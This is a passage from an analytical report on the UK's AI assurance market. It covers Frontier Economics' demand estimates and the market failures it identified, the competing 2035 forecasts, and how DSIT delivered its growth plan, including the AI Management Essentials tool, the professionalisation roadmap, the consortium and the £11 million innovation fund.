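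The top of the range is nearly five times the bottom, so Frontier was very unsure how much unmet demand there was. The "possible" demand makes more sense as spending that might happen if some obstacle to the market's growth were removed than as orders that suppliers are too busy to fill. If buyers were already offering an extra £1 billion, new firms would have good reason to enter the market.

Frontier Economics named four such obstacles. Economists call them market failures, reasons why buyers and sellers left to themselves trade less than would benefit everyone.

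Buyers of AI assurance may be unable to tell good audits from poor ones, a problem known as information asymmetry. Suppose one auditor spends three weeks testing a bank's credit-scoring model and charges £40,000, while another runs a quick software check for £10,000. If the bank can't tell which report is better, it will choose the cheaper one, and careful auditors will lose business. Poor checks seem to be common. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm.

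Positive externalities are benefits that go to people outside a transaction. Suppose a bias audit costs a recruitment firm £20,000, saves it £15,000 in complaints and lost clients, and is worth £30,000 to applicants whom the software would have wrongly rejected. The benefits total £45,000, but the firm would lose £5,000 by buying the audit. Teaching the firm about the risks of AI would not persuade it to buy, because it already knows these figures.

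Frontier also points to uncertainty about the AI market. For example, a start-up that wants to sell compliance tests to lenders has to build them before it knows what British regulators will ask for, or whether its customers will follow the EU AI Act instead. It is safer for the start-up to wait, and lenders have the same reason to delay buying.

The last obstacle is coordination failure. If ten banks buy the same AI product and agree on one test, the supplier can pay for a single audit and show the result to all of them. If each bank wants its own kind of evidence, the supplier has to pay for ten audits or refuse the requests. All ten banks would be better off with a common test, but no bank can create one alone.

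These explanations are plausible and fit well with what firms told the CDEI in 2022 about inconsistent providers and uncertain rules. However, Frontier based them on economic theory and the general character of the market, and its summary does not estimate how much each one reduces spending. The externality matters most for interpreting the gap, because spending that would mainly benefit other people may never happen without a law or a subsidy, however well buyers understand AI assurance.

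### Forecasts for 2035

Frontier projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035, which would require growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years from £1.01 billion in 2024. According to both Frontier and the body of DSIT's report, the market would reach that size if it kept growing at a similar rate to the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remained. Growth of 18.5% a year over those five years would mean that the market was worth about £430 million at the start of them.

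This growth rate is hard to reconcile with the jump from 17 specialised firms to 84. At 18.5% a year, the whole market would have had GVA of about £720 million in 2022. The 17 firms could have supplied only about £34 million of that, leaving about £685 million for AI developers and diversified firms. In 2024 they contributed £650 million, so they would have done slightly less assurance than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had made AI a concern for large companies in the meantime. Uneven growth could explain this, since the five-year rate is an average, but it seems more likely that many of the 84 firms already existed in 2022.

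Politicians presented the forecast differently. Peter Kyle wrote in his foreword that the market "could move beyond £6.53bn by 2035 if action is taken". Read strictly, this agrees with Frontier, since only growth beyond that figure would require action. But it can easily be read as saying that reaching £6.53 billion depends on government action, and *What is AI assurance*, an explainer from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, interpreted it that way. The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, called the market "set to grow six-fold" and referred to unlocking more than £6.5 billion. The increase would be £5.5 billion, because £1 billion of the market already existed. Frontier finished its work before the July 2024 election, so the projection is unlikely to measure the effect of the new government's plan.

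Ten months later, in DSIT's 2025 roadmap, the minister Feryal Clark gave a much higher figure, writing that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion GVA by 2035" if the country dealt with barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would take growth of about 30% a year. A ministerial statement to Parliament on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), instead gives the figure as a maximum, "as much as £18.8 billion".

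Neither document gives a source for the £18.8 billion figure. It could come from a faster-growth scenario in Frontier's assessment, since Frontier discussed policies that might raise the growth rate, but DSIT does not say so. The March 2023 sector study also has a headline figure of £18.8 billion, but that figure is for private investment in AI companies since 2016, so the match is probably a coincidence.

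A think tank's estimate is even easier to confuse with DSIT's. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth*, published in July 2024, suggested that the UK market could be worth £18 billion a year by 2030, within a global market of $276 billion. This estimate was for assurance technology, and its target date is five years earlier than DSIT's. It was part of a case for a government programme to build up the industry.

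| Forecast | Published | Size of UK market | By | Growth from £1.01 billion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics for DSIT | November 2024 | £6.53 billion GVA | 2035 | About 18.5% a year |
| DSIT roadmap | September 2025 | £18.8 billion GVA | 2035 | About 30% a year |
| Social Market Foundation | July 2024 | £18 billion a year | 2030 | Not directly comparable |

DSIT's main argument for expecting growth is that demand for assurance follows demand for AI. It cited a US forecast that the UK AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035, more than five times the $184 billion it gave for the global AI industry in 2024. DSIT's later sector study did find rapid growth, putting the UK AI sector's gross value added at £11.8 billion in 2024, about twice the 2023 figure. If assurance kept pace with that, even a growth estimate of 30% a year would be too low.

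Assurance may well grow more slowly than AI. Diversified companies brought in 96% of the AI sector's extra revenue in 2024, and they include large companies such as Amazon that can afford to do their own testing. When thousands of businesses use the same model, one good audit of it can also serve many of them, although each would still need to check its own use.

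## The growth plan, its reception and its delivery

DSIT's 2024 report ended with four actions to grow the market. Over the next two years DSIT published a roadmap for third-party assurance eight months late and abandoned a self-assessment tool. A promised website and terminology tool do not seem to have appeared.

### The four actions

DSIT attributed weak demand to a lack of knowledge. Firms that used AI knew little about its risks or how assurance could reduce them, and many could not tell which frameworks and rules applied to them. In response, DSIT planned an AI Assurance Platform, a website that would bring guidance, tools and services together. It would also host new material, starting with AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire for firms to check how well they manage AI.

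Two actions dealt with the shortage of independent checks. AI developers were the largest group of suppliers, but the public did not trust them to check their own products. Outside providers had no recognised way to prove the quality of their work, and often could not see enough of a model to test it properly. DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024. It also planned to develop new techniques with the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests the most powerful AI models, and to put more money into the Institute's grants.

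The remaining action was a terminology tool, which would define the words that different countries use and explain how they relate. DSIT had already started work on it with the US standards body NIST and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. The purpose was partly commercial, since a British firm that can describe its audits in American terms should find it easier to sell them in the US.

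Frontier Economics had identified five areas where policy could help the market grow faster. DSIT's plan covered them unevenly.

| Frontier's policy area | What the 2024 plan offered |
|---|---|
| Awareness of AI risks and the benefits of assurance | AI Assurance Platform, including AI Management Essentials |
| Incentives to use assurance | A possible link between AI Management Essentials and government procurement |
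| Accreditation of assurance products and professionals | No scheme, but a promise that the roadmap would explore the options |
| Support for research and development | Joint work with the AI Safety Institute, and more grant money |
| Assurance consortiums | None (DSIT announced one in 2025) |

The plan's largest gap was in incentives. It offered no subsidy or tax relief to firms that buy assurance, and it created no new duty to buy it. The closest thing to an incentive was the idea that companies selling AI to the government might one day have to complete the AI Management Essentials questionnaire. This would have rewarded assurance only indirectly, because a company could fill it in without hiring an assurance provider.

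### The platform, the questionnaire and the terminology tool

Computer Weekly reported that the platform had launched on 6 November 2024, the day the report came out. The report says only that DSIT "is seeking to develop" it. Neither the 2025 roadmap nor DSIT's January 2026 progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, mentions the platform or the terminology tool.

AI Management Essentials got further, with DSIT publishing a draft for consultation alongside the 2024 report and analysing 65 responses. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) describes this analysis. The draft was a questionnaire about an organisation's procedures rather than its products, and it drew on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework. Most respondents liked it. Their main complaints were that it used too much technical language and had the same questions for everyone.

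For example, a recruitment agency with 20 staff that subscribes to a CV screener would have faced the same questions as the company that built it, including some about training data that the agency cannot inspect. Respondents suggested separate routes through the questionnaire for organisations of different sizes and roles.

In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool. It accepted that the tool's scope was too broad, and planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI. This was a drastic step, given that most respondents to the consultation had asked for improvements, although DSIT also pointed to other support that small firms could already use.

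The decision also ended the procurement idea. An overwhelming majority of respondents had thought it would give companies a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also thought it could put smaller suppliers at a disadvantage, and some pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, called the tool clear in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, but wanted more support for small firms if procurement depended on it.

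DSIT also rejected requests to link the questions to particular laws, because the law changes too quickly. That is understandable, but general guidance on good management won't do much to improve business leaders' poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach.

Small firms still seem to want something similar. *AI Essentials* (2026), a blog post by the cyber security company CyberSmart, reports that in July 2026 the Federation of Small Businesses proposed an AI scheme that would combine self-assessment with independent audit. The post also gives a reason for caution, which is that only 3% of small businesses held Cyber Essentials, the government-backed cyber security certificate, in 2025.

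### Why the roadmap chose a profession

In the roadmap, published on 3 September 2025, DSIT compared three ways of showing customers that an assurance provider is good. For example, if a firm audits hiring software for bias, a professional body could certify the auditor, someone could certify the auditor's method, or UKAS could accredit the firm.

DSIT thought it was too early to certify assurance methods. Best practice was still changing, so a certificate could suggest that experts agreed when they did not, and would make it harder for a provider to improve its method later. Providers combine several techniques to suit each client, so it is hard to say what a certificate would cover. DSIT was also worried about cost. It cited a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many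 companies stayed out because of the expense.

A shortage of standards held back accreditation. UKAS needs a standard to assess a firm against, and assurance firms' services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write. At the time, UKAS was running only a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001.

An AI assurance profession can start before people agree on how to measure bias, because they can first agree on a code of ethics and a list of skills. DSIT had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security workers. But DSIT thought it was too early for a regulator of the AI assurance profession, and suggested beginning with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

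This order is reasonable, but it postpones the hardest problem, the lack of agreed criteria, so two certified auditors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool. The roadmap also excluded certification of AI products, which is closer to what the focus groups wanted, and a qualification held by an auditor they never meet is a poor substitute for it.

### The consortium

DSIT gave the work of building the profession to a consortium, which the government launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it has an initial term of one year. BCS leads it, and its other core members are UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The consortium also includes two independent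 experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall, and techUK runs an industry advisory group alongside it.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year. The main items are a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it, a skills framework, and a list of the information that assurance providers need from clients. The consortium will also recommend how to make the British framework compatible with those of other countries and how to develop the profession in the longer term.

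The skills framework has some research behind it. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied what AI auditors need to know. They found that auditors have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

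Access to information may be harder to improve. A review of a company's procedures might require only documents, while a thorough technical test can require access to the model itself. A list of what each service needs would help a client that is willing to cooperate but afraid of revealing too much, though it would not allow an auditor to compel an unwilling company to disclose anything. DSIT said that the government would explore ways to put good practice into effect later, but did not specify any.

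Several members have a stake in the result. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before DSIT chose professionalisation, and BSI sells a service that audits algorithms and datasets. They also have the relevant experience, so the work would be difficult to do without them.

By September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the information list as under way.

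### The £11 million fund

The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to check highly capable AI systems. DSIT promised to open the first round in spring 2026 and repeated the date in its January progress update. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated in July, lists the fund as active but shows no awards. In September techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the first round was probably late.

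Much of the £11 million innovation fund may already be committed to NPL. In January 2026 DSIT published a notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), of a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before VAT, for NPL to set up a centre that would develop and test methods for evaluating AI. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier. NPL called the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described it as part of the £11 million.

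If the contract came out of the fund, only £500,000 would be left for everyone else, about what DSIT gave four teams in its 2024 Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for new ways to audit AI for bias. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the whole fund. The centre may have separate money, since DSIT's progress update lists it and the fund side by side. NPL may also pass some of its money on. *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL's programme for an event on 10 November 2026, advertised details of "future funding and support opportunities".

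The joint work with the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has become less visible. The 2025 roadmap describes the Institute as focused on the security risks of advanced AI, which leaves out most ordinary assurance, such as checks on hiring software. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the Institute, together with NPL, supports the plan's measurement work. The government gave the Institute £240 million in its 2025 spending review, about 22 times the innovation fund.

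The people responsible for the plan have also changed. DSIT has been abolished, and NPL's launch programme lists a deputy director from the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as the government's main speaker. The same programme lists Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led DSIT's work on AI assurance, as director of AI assurance at Frontier Economics.

### Reactions from industry and researchers

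Trade and professional bodies welcomed the plan. In *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, techUK praised DSIT for building on existing expertise and working towards international standards. BSI, UKAS and the Chartered Quality Institute, all new members of the consortium, issued approving statements at its launch.

techUK's support came with requests. Its own report of December 2025, which MLex summarised in *UK should pursue more cohesive AI assurance system, tech group report urges* (2025), asked the government for stronger approaches to particular sectors and more cooperation between them. In 2024 DSIT had promised further sector guides, including one for financial services, but the roadmap said little about individual sectors.

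An expert quoted by ICAEW in early 2025 was less confident about the market itself. He thought more providers were trying to work out how to assure AI than were assuring it, partly because they did not know what to assure it against.

The Ada Lovelace Institute examined professionalisation more carefully in *Going pro* (2025), which calls existing assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute thought that companies might adopt assurance voluntarily to protect their reputations, win customers' trust and reassure investors, and that a profession could strengthen these motives.

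The argument is strongest for companies that already have a reason to get their AI audited. If a bank's investors want proof that its lending model is sound, a recognised qualification helps the bank choose an auditor they will believe. A company whose customers and investors never ask about AI gains little from the qualification. The institute has since joined the consortium, where it can press for higher standards, but it is now also partly responsible for the plan's success.

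Defence is a useful comparison because buyers there have unusually strong reasons to check what they buy. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner and colleagues, 2026), an Alan Turing Institute paper, draws on interviews to study the market. techUK's article of the same name lists what drives demand, including the danger of very costly errors, policy requirements, and the need to test suppliers' claims. Government bodies turn to outside providers when they lack skills or resources, or want an independent test. Despite this demand, outside providers have trouble getting information about the systems they are supposed to check, so more demand would not be enough to make the wider market work.

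All these reactions concern the policy or the state of the market, and none criticises Frontier's method of measuring it. BCS and techUK repeat the £1.01 billion figure as fact. The consortium's announcement contains two incompatible forecasts. BCS writes that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, while techUK's Sue Daley says it could grow six-fold over the next decade, which would make it about £6 billion.

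### Can the market grow without legal duties?

The government holds that AI will need assurance whatever the rules turn out to be, because companies will have to show that their systems are trustworthy and comply with the law. DSIT added that assurance can reduce risks now, while regulation is still developing. This is a good argument for helping firms learn about assurance, but it does not show that firms will pay for as much of it as the public needs.

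Private pressure on companies to get AI assurance appears to be growing. In 2025 the expert quoted by ICAEW said that companies could still get insurance without it. In June 2026 techUK reported that insurers were taking assurance into account, investors were asking for evidence of it, and buyers were starting to write AI governance into contracts. If large customers insist on audits, their suppliers will have to buy them even if no law requires it. However, techUK gave no figures, and it represents companies that would benefit from the trend.

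DSIT's own evidence is less encouraging. The economic analysis suggested that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations and might not appreciate its other benefits. DSIT also cited the DRCF's finding that British customers were increasingly looking to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when they chose assurance products. Some demand in Britain's voluntary market therefore already comes from legal duties abroad.

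In the earlier example, a recruitment firm would lose £5,000 by buying a bias audit that mainly benefits applicants. Under a voluntary system, the firm would buy the audit if a respected professional qualification made it more convincing and brought in another £6,000 of business, or if the government provided a £6,000 grant. A legal duty would require the firm to buy the audit even without either incentive.

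Introducing legal duties before standards exist has a serious drawback, because many firms would buy the cheapest audit. In July 2024, the Social Market Foundation proposed addressing this with a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards and £50 million in prizes and other payments for developing assurance technology. DSIT's work on skills and ethics could also prepare the way for later duties, but DSIT has not presented it as a step towards them.

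Without duties or subsidies, the market will probably grow fastest where buyers suffer most from a failure, as in defence and finance. It could therefore reach £6.53 billion while providing few of the audits that mainly protect job applicants.
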